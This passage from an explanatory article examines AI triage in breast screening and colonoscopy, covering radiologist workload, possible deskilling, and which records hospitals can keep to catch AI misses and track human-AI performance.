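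Ordinary technical failures matter too. The Swedish AI gave no score for 368 women. The service could send their scans to two radiologists instead, but a hospital that had cut staff to match the AI's promised savings might not be able to do that.

### People left with only the hard cases

If the AI takes the clear cases, the remaining ones will be harder on average. Radiologists in PRAIM spent 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. In the AI group, removing the scans tagged normal would have cut the number of readings by 59% but reading time by only about 46%, raising the average time per scan from about 50 seconds to 67. Radiologists expected to read as many scans per hour as before would then have a third more work.

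Harder cases may also be more tiring, and a radiologist would lose the easy ones that gave her a rest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes every case is equally tiring. The method could overestimate how much more a person can do when all the cases are hard.

Removing the normal scans might also help radiologists miss fewer cancers, because people are better at spotting things that appear more often. In the PRAIM group, about 16 in every 1,000 of the remaining women would have had a detected cancer, instead of about six. These studies don't show which effect would be larger. Trainees would probably lose out, because they learn what a healthy breast looks like from the many scans that the AI would now handle.

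### Does working with AI erode skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss is the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. It compared 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 in the three months after, all done without AI. The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

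Sánchez regards this as an early signal. Differences between the patients could explain the fall, and so could the season or a trend that had already begun. The study also can't show whether the fall lasts or whether it reflects a loss of skill. An endoscopist who has grown used to AI may still be able to spot polyps but take less care when working without it. More practice would do little to fix that, so a hospital would need a different remedy.

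Even if the whole fall was real, the centres should not necessarily give up AI. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 9 and 14 percentage points. If that share fell by six points when the AI was off, then even with the smaller gain, patients would be better off overall unless the AI was off in more than about 60% of examinations. This estimate combines results from different countries and assumes that skill loss does not also reduce the benefit when the AI is on. The loss matters more if the endoscopist has to work alone when the AI fails.

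A hospital could have endoscopists do some examinations without AI to stay in practice, but those patients would lose the benefit of AI. The endoscopists could practise on recorded examinations instead. In work such as reading scans, the PRAIM safety net is another option, because the radiologist makes her own full judgement and the patient still gets the AI's help, although this saves her no time.

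### What to record

Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, point out that tracking who contributed what becomes difficult but essential once people and AI make decisions together. A hospital should at least be able to tell whether its division of work is failing at night, on one type of scanner or only when the AI misses something, and a total error rate can't show that.

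| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer, the person's first answer if she gave one, and the final decision | Who is usually right when they disagree? |
| Misses and false alarms separately, with the harm from each | Is the balance between them still acceptable? |
| Time of day, cases since the last break and cases in the shift | Do people catch fewer errors when tired or busy? |
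| Patient group, equipment and software version | Where does the AI do badly? |
| Time spent on each case, and cases that the AI could not process | Does the arrangement really save work? |

The software version matters because an update can change which cases people see. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the AI system that MASAI used. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. There was no real difference for interval cancers. In an arrangement like MASAI's, the update would give a second reader more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but no more of the ones they miss.

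Misses are the hardest errors to record, because a wrongly cleared patient goes home and nobody sees the error. Sánchez describes an AI for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the AI had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors had not noticed because they saw only its alerts, one patient at a time.

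Rereading a sample of the cases an AI has cleared helps only if errors are fairly common. Radiologists in PRAIM found about one cancer in every 7,700 scans that the AI had tagged normal, so they would probably find none in a sample of 1,000. A screening service instead has to link its records to a cancer registry, as the Swedish team did, and wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

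Rereading is also useful in a system that passes only some cases to a person. The hospital sees the person's answers only for those cases, so it can't tell whether she would have done better on the ones the AI kept. Similarly, Mou and colleagues point out that a system that has stopped passing cases to a tired expert gets no evidence that she has recovered, and they suggest passing some on occasionally to find out. Where an error could do serious harm, the hospital could have both the person and the AI judge a random sample of the AI's cases, then follow up any disagreement.

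Sánchez proposes tracking how often doctors override the AI and how well they work without it, but says nobody has yet validated either as a safety measure. An override rate means little until the hospital knows whether the doctors or the AI were right. German radiologists' rejection of 1,156 warnings could reflect good judgement or missed cancers.

Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers. This would be unfair to the workers and could spoil the data, because a radiologist who expects her manager to count her disagreements with the AI has a reason to agree with it. A hospital could reduce this risk by keeping individual records out of staff appraisals and giving managers only the error rates for each shift, workload and type of case.
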